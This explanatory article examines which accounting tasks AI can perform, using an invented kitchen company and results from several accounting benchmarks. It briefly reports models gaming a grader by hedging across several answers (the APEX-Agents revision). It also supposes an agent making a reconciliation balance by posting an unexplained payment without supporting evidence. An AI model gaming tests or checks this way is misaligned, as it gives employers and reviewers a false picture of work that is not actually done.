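# What AI can take over in accounting and similar professional work, and what depends on other people

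## What accountants do and the claim about AI

Accounting is the work of recording what an organisation earns, spends, owns and owes, checking the record, and explaining it to the people who rely on it. Owners use accounts to run a business, lenders use them to decide on loans, and governments use them to collect tax. Much of the work follows written rules and happens on a computer, which is why forecasts of how artificial intelligence will affect office jobs often mention accounting. But accountants also depend on other people to find missing invoices, agree to estimates and sign off on results. Law, consulting, tax advice and medicine involve a similar mixture, though the individual steps are easier to see in accounting.

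### One month at a small company

Penrose Kitchens, an invented company with 25 employees, builds and fits kitchens and sells about $300,000 of work a month. It employs a bookkeeping clerk, an accountant and a part-time controller, the senior accountant who manages the company's books and is accountable for them. Outside firms supply a tax adviser and an auditor.

In March the company buys $18,400 of timber on 30 days' credit. Under double-entry bookkeeping, the clerk records the purchase twice, as a debit to the materials account, where the value went, and as a credit to accounts payable, the bills the company has yet to pay. When the fitters finish a kitchen, the clerk sends a $26,000 invoice, debits accounts receivable (what customers owe) and credits sales. These accounts together make up the general ledger, in which total debits must equal total credits. According to the Bureau of Labor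 Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, part of the US government's occupational handbook, clerks may also handle payroll, billing and overdue accounts, and many of these tasks require them to talk to clients.

At the end of the month the clerk reconciles the bank account, comparing the company's own record with the bank's and explaining every difference. The bank statement shows $212,350 and the ledger shows $209,870, a gap of $2,480. A cheque for $3,100 has not cleared yet, so the bank's figure is too high by that amount. The bank has also charged a $45 fee that nobody entered. The last difference is a $575 card payment to a name the clerk does not recognise. She enters the fee from the statement in a minute, but for the card payment she has to wait until the workshop manager, who made it, tells her what he bought. He is at a customer's house and does not answer until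 the next afternoon.

The accountant then records accruals, which are March costs that haven't been billed yet. He can estimate electricity from earlier bills and the season, and puts in $2,900. A freelance fitter who worked in the last week of March hasn't sent an invoice, and only the site supervisor knows how many days he worked. The accountant must also set a bad-debt reserve, which the company deducts from profit to cover invoices it may never collect. A housebuilder owes Penrose $64,000 and is 75 days late. Accounting standards require an estimate of the loss, but two competent accountants could arrive at different figures.

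All this is part of the month-end close, the monthly work of completing and checking the accounts. The controller reviews the draft for numbers that make no sense. Materials have jumped from 31% of sales to 38%, a difference of $21,000 on sales of $300,000. She finds that the clerk entered a $21,000 timber invoice twice, once from the paper copy and once from the emailed one. With the duplicate removed, March shows a profit of $31,000 before any reserve for the housebuilder. The controller has to choose the size of that reserve. A reserve of $10,000 would leave a profit of $21,000, and one of $40,000 would result in a loss of $9,000.

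She takes the results to the owner, who wants to know whether she can afford two more fitters. The owner mentions that the housebuilder rang last week to say that his bank had frozen his credit. That wasn't in the ledger, and it changes the reserve. Explaining results is a standard part of the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* lists written reports and face-to-face meetings with managers and clients among accountants' duties. According to the bureau's survey of job requirements, 97.2% of accountants and auditors needed more than basic people skills in 2024.

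In April the tax adviser files the company's return for the previous calendar year. She starts from the profit in the books and adjusts it, because tax law and accounting standards count some items differently. US law, for instance, generally allows a deduction for a bad debt only once the debt has become worthless, so she can't deduct a reserve like the one the controller set. Other adjustments depend on information only the owner has, such as how much of the van's mileage was private. Advisers also help clients with upcoming decisions, such as whether to buy a new saw before or after the year ends.

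Penrose's bank lends to it on condition that an outside firm audits the accounts every year. The external auditor did not prepare the accounts, and that independence matters a great deal to the bank. He traces a sample of invoices to delivery notes and bank receipts, writes to customers to confirm what they owe, and asks the controller to defend her reserve. He then signs an opinion on whether the statements contain a material misstatement, an error large enough to change the decision of someone who relies on them. Larger organisations also employ internal auditors, who do similar checks from inside and look for waste and fraud. In the United States, a Certified Public Accountant, who is licensed by a state, must sign the reports that publicly traded companies file with the securities regulator.

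### Routine and non-routine work

Economists who study technology and employment usually break this kind of work into tasks, each with its own output. Reconciling the bank account is one task and setting the reserve is another. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. The approach owes much to Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They wanted to know why firms that bought computers also hired more graduates, so they looked at which tasks computers could do instead of how educated the workers were.

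"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A task is non-routine if people can do it but nobody understands the rules well enough to write them in code. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A non-routine task can be easy for people. Most adults steer a car through city traffic and read scrawled handwriting on a cheque without effort, but both tasks were non-routine in 2003. Among office tasks, the paper classes record-keeping and calculation as routine, and medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing others as non-routine. It includes bookkeepers among its examples of workers whose calculating and communicating functions computers had already taken over.

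Their model makes the effect on the remaining work precise. Output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers appear as a sum, so each can replace the other one for one, and a falling price of computing drags down what routine work can earn. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum. An extra unit of it adds β × ((L_R + C) / L_N)^(1−β) to output, an amount that grows as computers become plentiful. If β is one half and routine input quadruples while non-routine labour stays the same, each further unit of non-routine labour is worth twice as much. In Penrose's terms, cheap ledgers make a good controller more valuable.

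To test this, Autor and colleagues combined task ratings from the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. They scored each kind of task by its position in the 1960 distribution, so that the 1960 average was 50. By 1998 non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, had risen to 62.2 and non-routine analytic work to 58.7. Routine cognitive work had fallen to 44.4 from about 52 in 1980. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. They estimate that the task changes explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations. This association cannot prove that computers were the cause, though Autor and colleagues checked that rising education and the growing number of women at work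 were not the main explanation.

The boundary they drew depended on the technology of the time. They wrote that the need for explicit instructions was "at present" a binding constraint, and that pattern-recognising software such as neural networks was being developed but had played little part so far. Language models learn from examples and need no such instructions. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, point out that models of GPT-4's generation reached passing scores on the US bar exam, which tests the sort of legal writing that the 2003 scheme classed as beyond computers. Any argument that part of professional work will stay with people therefore needs a different boundary.

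### The claim in three premises

One proposal draws it between well-defined tasks and stakeholder work. A well-defined task has a goal, inputs and a test of correctness that are fixed before work starts, and it needs nobody else's consent or information. A stakeholder is anyone whose information, agreement or confidence the work does need: a client, manager, auditor, lender or regulator. Stakeholder work is work that cannot be finished without them. The claim about AI then has three premises:

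1. Professional jobs divide into well-defined tasks and stakeholder work.
2. AI can do the well-defined tasks and cannot do the stakeholder work.
3. The human part of the job therefore shifts towards stakeholder work.

This distinction differs from the one between routine and non-routine work. At Penrose, matching bank entries is both routine and well-defined. Working out how an accounting standard applies to an unusual lease is non-routine, yet it can be well-defined if the controller supplies the contract, the question and a way to check the answer. Asking the workshop manager what he bought for $575 takes no expertise, but it is stakeholder work. The reserve for the housebuilder is harder to classify. Setting it takes technical judgement to choose among defensible answers under professional standards. The accountant could do that alone at his desk, so it is not obviously stakeholder work,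 but there is no answer key either.

People in the profession make versions of the argument. In Bloomberg Government's *Technical Mastery Isn't Enough for CPAs in an AI-First World* (2026), James O'Dowd, who runs the firm Patrick Morgan, writes that reconciliation, classification, sampling and documentation follow defined logic and that AI can take over large portions of them outright. He says machines can replicate the first 80% of traditional output, leaving "judgment, context, skepticism, and system design", and elsewhere he adds empathy and the ability to advise. This list covers more than stakeholder work, since an accountant can be sceptical or design a system alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise expects the automation of data entry to make accountants' advisory and analytical duties more prominent, and some clerks to move from entering figures to analysing clients' books.

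Gupta and Kumar reject the idea that when AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the job survives with the rest. They consider agents, AI systems that use software and take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. In their example, an agent can close the monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer can catch the remaining errors across fifty such agents. An employer would then have little reason to move its bookkeepers onto the leftover 20%, and would instead abolish the role and keep a small team for exceptions. The numbers are hypothetical, but the example matters for the third premise, which describes what the remaining people do but not how many of them there are. All three premises could hold even if an office employed half as many accountants.

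### The forecasts

Much of the public argument concerns that number. The forecast that names accountants most directly came from Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, in a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, which The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes at length. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI", and that this would happen "within the next 12 to 18 months", which puts the deadline between February and August 2027. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reported the interview under a headline about all white-collar work.

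Suleyman later objected to that reading, and by June 2026 he was insisting on the word "tasks". That month, Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, counted him as the latest AI leader to retreat from the job loss narrative. "So that does not mean jobs," he told The Verge, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. He explained that jobs were the broader category and tasks were their components.

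The forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was about jobs from the start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) reported his warning that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The wording is the reporters' paraphrase of their interview with him. They listed technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk.

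His later statements vary, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, lists them in order. In a January 2026 essay Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people move to the other 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". That is close to the third premise, but adds that each worker produces about ten times as much. In June he again warned of lasting job losses, which he thought might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In September 2026 Anthropic set out three levels of possible disruption to the US job market. The headline figure in Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, was a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years.

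Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, expects much less in the near term. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote in July 2026, or at least not because of AI. He argued that people still have to direct AI systems and catch their errors, and that no occupation in the US government's task database has all its tasks handled by Claude, the company's model. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, also considers a jobs apocalypse unlikely, though he thinks entry-level jobs will probably be affected. "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," he said in August 2026, in remarks that Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) relays from the *Washington Post*.

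The economist Luis Garicano answers Amodei and Suleyman in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. For the sake of argument, he accepts their view of the technology, but he disputes the consequences they draw from it because he and his co-authors Jin Li and Yanhui Wu hold that firms buy bundles of tasks, and that some bundles are costly to split. "AI will not produce mass unemployment in rich economies that can fund the transition," he writes. He expects many of the surviving jobs to involve working with AI, settling conflicts inside firms and taking responsibility for decisions, and he accepts that the disruption to junior career ladders is real.

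## Well-defined tasks and how well AI does them

Whether AI can take over the well-defined part of a job depends on how strictly one reads "well-defined". The strict reading sets four conditions, and a task has to meet all of them before the work starts:

1. Someone has stated the goal.
2. The inputs are available to whoever does the work.
3. There is a test of correctness that separates a right answer from a wrong one.
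4. Nobody else has to agree to anything or supply any information.

Inputs can count as available even if they take time to find, as when an accountant has to search eighty files for one contract. The test of correctness can be slow, too. It may be a total that has to match, or a second accountant who redoes the work, provided that two competent people would reach the same answer. The condition about other people excludes some work that otherwise seems well defined. At Penrose Kitchens, the accountant can use documents he already has to draft an entry that writes off a small debt. If company policy requires the controller to approve write-offs, drafting the entry is a well-defined task, but recording it in the ledger is not.

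A well-defined task need not be routine, easy or short. It can lack the explicit rules that make a task routine in Autor and colleagues' sense, as long as someone can recognise a correct result. It can also be very hard. Rebuilding two years of lost accounts from bank statements and invoices would defeat many clerks, but the task meets all four conditions if the documents exist. Matching 12,000 card transactions to receipts is well defined too, though it could take a clerk weeks. Approving a reserve can take only a minute, but only the owner can do it.

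### Three examples

In the March bank reconciliation at Penrose, the clerk could explain everything except the workshop manager's $575 card payment. Suppose he had put the receipt in the folder and it showed a delivery of plywood. She would subtract the uncleared $3,100 cheque from the bank balance of $212,350, and the $45 fee and the $575 for plywood from the ledger balance of $209,870, and get $209,250 both times. The task would then be well-defined, because she could finish it without anyone's help. The goal is to explain every difference, the inputs are the statement, ledger and receipts, and the test is that the two adjusted balances agree and a document supports each adjustment.

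Without the receipt, the clerk could still make the balances agree by charging the $575 to materials, and both figures would come to $209,250 as before. But she would have no evidence that the purchase was materials. It might have been a drill that belongs with the company's equipment, or something for the manager's own house that he has to pay back. The entry would lack the required supporting document, and she would need the manager to tell her what he bought.

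Most of the work fits the definition again if the goal is to reconcile whatever the documents support and list the evidence needed for the rest. For example, in the Riverbend case from *OfficeTown* (2026), a paper that tests AI agents on simulated office work, a manager asks for spreadsheets covering unexplained customer deposits, card payments and supplier credits, and supplies 35 files that do not settle everything. The agent has to reconcile what it can, explain the remaining differences and identify the evidence needed before anyone makes an adjustment. The agent's task has a definite end, although somebody still has to get that evidence.

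Classifying a lease takes more expertise. Penrose rents a new saw, worth $60,000, for five years at $1,000 a month. US accounting standards treat a lease as a finance lease, much like a purchase on credit, if it meets any one of five criteria: ownership passes to the customer at the end, the customer is reasonably certain to use an option to buy, the lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, the payments are worth substantially all of the asset's value, or the asset is so specialised that its owner would have no other use for it. Otherwise it is an operating lease.

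Many companies read "major part" as 75% and "substantially all" as 90%. If the controller adopts those thresholds and specifies a seven-year life and a 6% interest rate, the rest is calculation and careful reading. Five years out of seven is 71%. The present value of the sixty payments (what they are worth today after allowing for interest) is about $51,700, or 86% of the price. The saw is a standard model, and the contract contains neither a transfer of ownership nor an option to buy. Any competent accountant with the same inputs would therefore classify it as an operating lease.

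That would change if the contract let Penrose buy the saw at the end for $11,000, roughly what it should be worth by then. Whether the company is "reasonably certain" to buy depends on the owner's plans and on how an accountant weighs them, so neither the information nor the test of correctness is settled in advance. If the price were $2,000, the lease would clearly be a finance lease, because almost any owner would buy at that price. An employer therefore can't tell from a task's name alone whether it is well defined. For "Classify this lease," that depends on a clause in the contract and on what the controller decided beforehand.

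### Month-end work in simulated companies

AI systems could pass accounting exams well before they could do much accounting work. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional exams when its prompt included ten worked examples (cited in Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, *APEX-Accounting*, 2026). Woosung Chun, finance chief of the accounting-software firm DualEntry, says his company tested 19 later models on 101 accounting workflows, and models that handled conceptual questions reasonably well often failed at bank reconciliations and the month-end close.

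APEX-Accounting tests how well AI does the month-end close. Mercor, which hires professionals to write test and training material for AI developers, built it with the financial-software company Ramp and launched it in July 2026. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote sixteen tasks for each of ten fictional companies. Each company's records stop at a month-end close, and its tasks draw on about 73 files on average, mostly spreadsheets and PDFs. Of the 160 tasks, 61 are reconciliations, 45 involve schedules and accruals, 26 are data entry, and 28 are variance analyses, which explain why figures differ from the budget or from an earlier period.

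The AI agent receives a short request of the sort a manager might send. It gets no list of files and no explanation of methods that a competent accountant would know. It can use 91 software tools to read documents, run code and work in accounting software, and has up to 500 steps. For each task, an expert wrote a model answer and a rubric with an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for the final answer. Another AI model grades the answers. Benchek and colleagues compared its grades with the majority verdict of three human experts on 1,687 criteria, and they matched on 97.1%.

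They also checked that the files alone were enough to solve the tasks and that each task had one defensible answer. Experts who had never seen the material redid 20 tasks from the request and the files. Their answers differed from the reference answers on 3 of 276 criteria, all in the same task. Vague questions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the low scores.

Nine AI models each attempted every task eight times. The main score is the share of criteria that a model's answer met, averaged over three of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 56.4%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 52.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 51.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored lowest, at 24.4%. Fable 5's score varied only moderately with the kind of work. It met 58.6% of the criteria for data entry, 59.4% for reconciliation and 51.0% for schedules and accruals.

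A partly correct reconciliation isn't finished, so Benchek and colleagues also counted the tasks on which an answer met every criterion. Fable 5 solved 9.5% of tasks in a single run. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% at least once in eight attempts, the highest of any model. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, but it solved only 2.6% of tasks all eight times. No model produced a fully correct answer in any run for 93 of the 160 tasks (58%).

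One of Mercor's published sample tasks shows how an answer can look finished and be wrong. An invented Philadelphia law firm pays some costs for its clients and recovers the money later, so it should record those costs as an asset rather than an expense. The agent has to compare the firm's register of these advances with the general ledger and find any costs recorded in the wrong place. Muse Spark 1.1 found that both were zero and reported that they agreed. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an expense, which is why the ledger showed no asset. The model had located the bills but never opened the addendum that governed how to treat them. Its answer met 11 of the 24 criteria.

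Benchek and colleagues developed a classification of errors with accounting experts and had an AI model apply it to 74 low-scoring runs by the top three models. The main cause was faulty reasoning in 53 runs, failure to gather the right information in ten, neglect of part of the instructions in eight, and poor planning or failure to self-correct in three. Misuse of a software tool was not the main cause in any run. Typically the model found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong basis or source. In seven runs it worked something out correctly and later dropped or contradicted it. Fable 5 released a restricted donation of $15,000 because it mistook a programme director's report for the donor's written permission, although the files contained everything it needed, including whose permission was required.

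A higher spending limit and better software helped only some models. When Benchek and colleagues raised the limit from $1 to $50 per task, Fable 5 went from 11.8% to 55.2%, mainly because it is expensive to run and could barely start a task on $1. Muse Spark 1.1 gained 4.7 points from the same increase. At the $50 limit, Fable 5 used about $32 a run and Muse Spark about $5. Replacing the standard software around the models with a version modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by 1.2 points on average. The models themselves seem to have been the main limit on scores in July.

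The July scores also come from unusually difficult tasks. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models did too well on many of them for the scores to distinguish the models, and kept the companies with the hardest tasks. They used three models to measure difficulty, which could have put those models' successors at a disadvantage, although two of the successors came first and third. The 56.4% score therefore reflects the harder part of month-end work. A bookkeeper's ordinary week contains plenty of tasks like the discarded ones, so AI could presumably have completed a larger share of that week in July.

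### The November scores and the omissions

In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led, meeting 71.5% of the criteria, give or take 4.8 points, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Gemini 4 Carbon had 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 70.4%. The top score was fifteen points higher than four months earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now describes a set of 100 tasks with 1,475 criteria, compared with 160 tasks in July. Mercor averages four runs instead of three, and its grading model penalises answers that hedge between several possibilities. None of the top five models in November was in the July test, so they have no earlier scores for comparison.

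Such revisions can raise or lower scores. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor revised a sister test of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Mercor found that models were gaining marks by offering several answers, because the grader only checked whether the correct one was present. It began giving such answers zero, which lowered some older models' scores by more than 20% on one measure. It also clarified the tasks, and scores rose overall. If Mercor removed or clarified ambiguous accounting tasks in the same way, part of the fifteen-point rise comes from the new task set. Some of the rise is very probably real, since the models are newer and the grading of hedged answers is stricter, but the two headline figures aren't enough to work out how much.

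Mercor still reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of the accounting tasks at the first attempt. Results in other professions suggest that consistency can be much better than it was in July. GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the revised banking, consulting and law tasks in all four of its runs. Succeeding in all four runs is easier than succeeding in all eight, and the tasks are different, so this is only a rough indication for accounting.

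In either version, the test covers a limited part of the profession. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) state in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that it excludes tax, audit, external reporting, the consolidation of several companies' accounts, work in several currencies, and how agents behave when they need clarification. Before choosing the hardest tasks, Benchek and colleagues removed 24 in which the right response was to refuse or ask a question, because there were too few to be useful and someone would have had to answer the questions. Their classification of errors includes failing to ask for clarification, but none of the 74 failures fell under it, which is unsurprising because such tasks had been removed. In their view, staff accountants constantly use the skill of knowing when to ask.

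APEX-Agents 1.1 comes a little closer. Its tasks depend on preferences that appear only in a company's emails and documents, and the instructions state that such information exists. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Both scored considerably better on a task when they did search. But the answer is always in the files. An agent reconciling Penrose's bank account without the $575 receipt would have to notice that it can't find the receipt by searching, and the APEX scores don't measure that.

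### Real ledgers

Each APEX company also stops at a single month-end, so an error can't spread into the next month. In July 2025 a New York research team called Penrose (no relation to the invented kitchen company) published AccountingBench, an earlier test in which errors could spread. AI models closed the books of a real subscription-software business every month for a year, and their results were compared with a Certified Public Accountant's books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the team's results. After the first month the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, but by the end they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

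The errors built up because models sometimes recorded a transaction before they understood the source data, and then struggled to undo it. The next month's books started from the wrong balance, which made the new figures harder to explain, and eventually the models gave up trying to correct them. Several generations of models have appeared since 2025, so the 15% is weak evidence of what AI can do now. The way errors carry over still matters when interpreting a single month's score, because a clean close in March depends on February's books being right.

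*Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026), a more recent test, uses 118 transactions in crypto-assets such as Bitcoin from the real ledgers of seven organisations, with identifying names removed. For each transaction, a model received the amounts, the accounts the money moved between, information about the other party, earlier payments of the same kind and the organisation's full list of ledger accounts. It had to write the complete journal entry that the organisation had posted. Twelve models attempted each transaction three times. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average score, 77.43%. Kimi K3 wrote a fully correct entry in at least one of its three attempts for 56.78% of transactions, the most of any model.

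Khattab and colleagues then scored the parts of each model's best attempt separately. Averaged over the twelve models, the amounts matched the real entry 97.8% of the time, and the debits and credits were on the correct sides 98.1% of the time. But models chose the right deciding account, the one that carries the main accounting decision, only 56.3% of the time. The median organisation had 569 accounts to choose from, and one deposit of digital dollars could belong to either of two accounts depending on which trading strategy it came from. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in Penrose, where a $575 purchase could go to materials, small tools or vehicle costs.

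The benchmark covers a single operation in an unusual area of accounting, and the correct answer is whatever the organisation recorded. Khattab and colleagues acknowledge that another accountant might legitimately have used a different account. These tasks are therefore only borderline well-defined, because correctness partly depends on the organisation's habits. The models could see the organisation's earlier entries, which show some of those habits, but evidently didn't always make good use of them.

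Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* compares AI models with outsourced accountants at sorting the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses into accounts. A panel of independent accountants set the right answers. The best general-purpose model got 81% right, or 87% with extra instructions and tools. Five models beat the outsourced accountants, who must therefore have scored below 81%. Digits sells accounting software and reports 97.8% for its own product, so its choice of test and comparison deserves caution. Still, an employer considering AI for this work should compare the AI's error rate with that of the people who do it now, which isn't zero.

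### Reliability and checks

Even a high score on each entry leaves a fair chance that a batch contains a mistake. Suppose an AI system prepares twenty entries and has a 98% chance of getting each one right. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times:

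0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

At 98% accuracy per entry, one in three batches of twenty entries would contain at least one error. The chance of getting all n entries right is p^n, where p is the accuracy per entry. At 200 entries, that chance is under 2%. To have a 95% chance of getting a batch of twenty entirely right, the system would need 99.74% accuracy on each entry.

A model's errors on repeated attempts are not independent. In the July APEX results, Fable 5 solved 9.5% of tasks in one run. If every attempt at every task had independently had that chance of success, the model would have solved about 55% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, and its chance of solving a given task all eight times would have been less than one in a hundred million. It actually solved 20.1% at least once and 1.9% all eight times, because its successes and failures were concentrated on certain tasks. Running a model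 several times and picking the most common answer therefore helps much less than it would if errors were independent, since the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

When errors cluster like this, the chance that a whole batch of entries is correct rises above 67%, but a batch that contains errors tends to contain more of them. For example, an AI system that misreads one supplier's invoices might get all of that supplier's entries wrong and every other entry right.

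Checks change the sum by catching errors before they do harm. Suppose a check finds some share c of the wrong entries, and that whoever or whatever corrects them does so properly. The chance that an entry is still wrong falls from 2% to 2% × (1 − c). For the same twenty independent entries:

| Share of wrong entries that the check catches | Chance that an entry is right afterwards | Chance that all twenty are right |
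|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 67% |
| One tenth | 98.2% | 70% |
| Half | 99.0% | 82% |
| Nine tenths | 99.8% | 96% |

Accounting has more built-in checks than most office work. Total debits must equal total credits, the ledger must agree with the bank, and the sum of customers' unpaid invoices must equal the balance in accounts receivable. Computers run these checks easily, which is a large part of why accounting looks so suitable for AI. But each check catches only certain errors. When the clerk at Penrose entered a timber invoice twice, both entries balanced, and only the controller's review caught the duplicate.

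Crypto Accounting Bench suggests that a balance check would miss most errors. Across 4,248 attempts, models chose the wrong deciding account 1,997 times and had an incorrect amount 198 times. Khattab and colleagues also replaced every amount in a correct entry with 999.99. The entry still balanced, since both sides were equally wrong, and it passed every check except the one that directly tested whether the accounting was right. If a tenth of a system's errors are in the amounts, and balance checks catch all of those and nothing else, the chance of twenty clean entries rises from 67% to 70%. Comparing each entry with how the company previously treated the same supplier would catch different errors, and probably more of them.

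An agent could also satisfy a check without fixing the error, for example by posting Penrose's unexplained $575 to materials. A check on the totals therefore also has to require a document for every reconciling item.

Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, compared programmed rules with AI agents. They generated a full year of tax filings for fictional Brazilian companies, planted errors in them, and measured each method by the fines a company could expect for missed errors plus 250 reais of professional time for each false alarm. In 30 companies, each with one error that a rule could detect and one that required judgement, the rules caught the detectable error 28 times and never caught the other. An agent using one of Google's Gemini models found 57.8% of both kinds. It could run the same rules as a tool, as its instructions stated, but it missed many errors that the rules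 would have found at no cost.

Combining the rules' findings with the agent's cut the expected cost from about 9,140 reais per company to 5,073. That is a good reason to run the checks automatically rather than leave the decision to the agent. The agent figures are probably too favourable, because a file in the system revealed the types of error and the agent had read it in most of the runs that Theodoro and Theodoro examined. They treat all these results as exploratory.

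Their later experiments, with better rules and scanned documents, favoured the rules more strongly. An improved set of rules that could also read scans had an expected cost of 108 reais on clean scans, against 5,699 for the best agent, and kept a smaller lead on poor scans. On a new set of companies, adding an agent to the rules found 9 more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. Using the same AI model only to transcribe the scanned pages, and letting the rules do the comparing, cost less than adding the agent in 54 of 60 companies and never cost more.

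The rules had an advantage because Theodoro and Theodoro chose which types of error to plant, while real books contain errors that nobody has written a rule for. Small changes can also make a rule fail. When the delivery stamps on some documents spelled out the month, the rules found none of the 15 errors that depended on those stamps, and an AI agent found all 15. A rule rewritten for the new format would have found them too.

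## Technical judgement

Once the owner of Penrose Kitchens had mentioned the housebuilder's frozen credit, the controller could set the reserve alone. Setting it still isn't a well-defined task, because no test separates a right reserve from a wrong one. Dividing professional jobs into only well-defined tasks and stakeholder work leaves out technical judgements like this one.

International Standard on Auditing 200, which sets out an auditor's overall duties, defines professional judgement as "the application of relevant training, knowledge and experience", within the auditing, accounting and ethical standards, to decide what to do in a particular audit. Under that standard, a judgement is sound if it applies the principles competently and fits the facts the auditor knew by the date of the audit report. Two auditors can therefore reach different figures through sound judgement, and a sound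 judgement can still turn out badly.

### Three cases

US accounting standards allow several methods of estimating the loss on unpaid invoices. Where a company has hundreds of small customers, past loss rates settle most of the question. The housebuilder is a single large debtor in trouble, so Penrose has to assess him individually. Suppose the controller and the accountant both consider the same three outcomes for his $64,000 and differ only over how likely each one is:

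| Outcome | Loss | Controller's probability | Accountant's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pays in full | $0 | 35% | 60% |
| He goes bankrupt and pays 30 cents in the dollar | $44,800 | 45% | 30% |
| He pays nothing | $64,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Expected loss | | $32,960 | $19,840 |

The controller's reserve turns March's profit of $31,000 into a loss of $1,960, while the accountant's leaves Penrose with a profit of $11,160. The multiplication is trivial. They disagree about how often a builder in this position recovers, and no accounting rule gives the answer.

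The external auditor has to decide how large an error must be to count as material. Auditors commonly start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of profit before tax or between 0.5% and 1% of sales. If Penrose reported $240,000 before tax last year on sales of $3.6 million, those rules give $12,000 and a range of $18,000 to $36,000. A $15,000 error would be material by the profit rule but not by the sales rule. An error below all these thresholds can also matter. If the bank can recall its loan when profit falls below $230,000, an $11,000 overstatement would hide a breach. Staff of the US securities regulator warned listed companies in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, for reasons like this.

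The third case is the going-concern assessment. US standards require managers to consider whether their company will probably be unable to pay its debts as they fall due in the year after it issues its accounts. Penrose has $209,250 in the bank after the March reconciliation and costs of $269,000 a month, of which $93,000 is materials. If sales fell by 15% and the materials bill fell in proportion, the company would roughly break even. If they fell by 25%, it would lose $20,750 a month and run out of cash in about ten months, unless the owner laid people off. Whether there is substantial doubt about the company's survival depends on which forecast is realistic and whether the bank would renew its loan. Finding out about the loan is stakeholder work, because only the bank knows whether it would renew.

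A company can turn some of this judgement into well-defined tasks by setting rules in advance. If an audit firm's manual sets materiality at 5% of pre-tax profit, a junior or an AI system can calculate it. The controller's thresholds made the saw lease easy to classify in the same way. But the manual's author probably didn't know about Penrose's loan condition, so somebody still has to notice it.

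### Why judgement might be safe from AI

The usual argument that AI will leave technical judgement to people has three steps. Professional rules alone don't settle the answer. Accountants fill the gap with experience that they can't fully put into words. And because there is no single right answer, nobody can train or test a machine against one.

All three cases show that the rules don't settle every question, but a language model doesn't depend on explicit rules and can produce a reserve for the housebuilder, with reasons, in seconds. Noticing that the rules don't settle a question is harder, and early models were poor at it. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 2 and other models of that period on whether company accounts complied with international and German rules. None of them identified the cases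 whose correct label was "Unclear", probably because they were overconfident in answering yes or no. In *AuditBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models could detect errors in financial statements but had trouble explaining them and citing the relevant standards. Both studies tested models several generations old, so their results are more useful for deciding what to test in current models than for judging what AI does now.

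Some accounting experience is tacit. Penrose's controller thought a materials bill at 38% of sales was wrong before she knew why. But auditors have to write down far more of their reasoning than most workers. International auditing standards require working papers that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand its significant judgements. Firms hold thousands of such files, and a model can learn from them.

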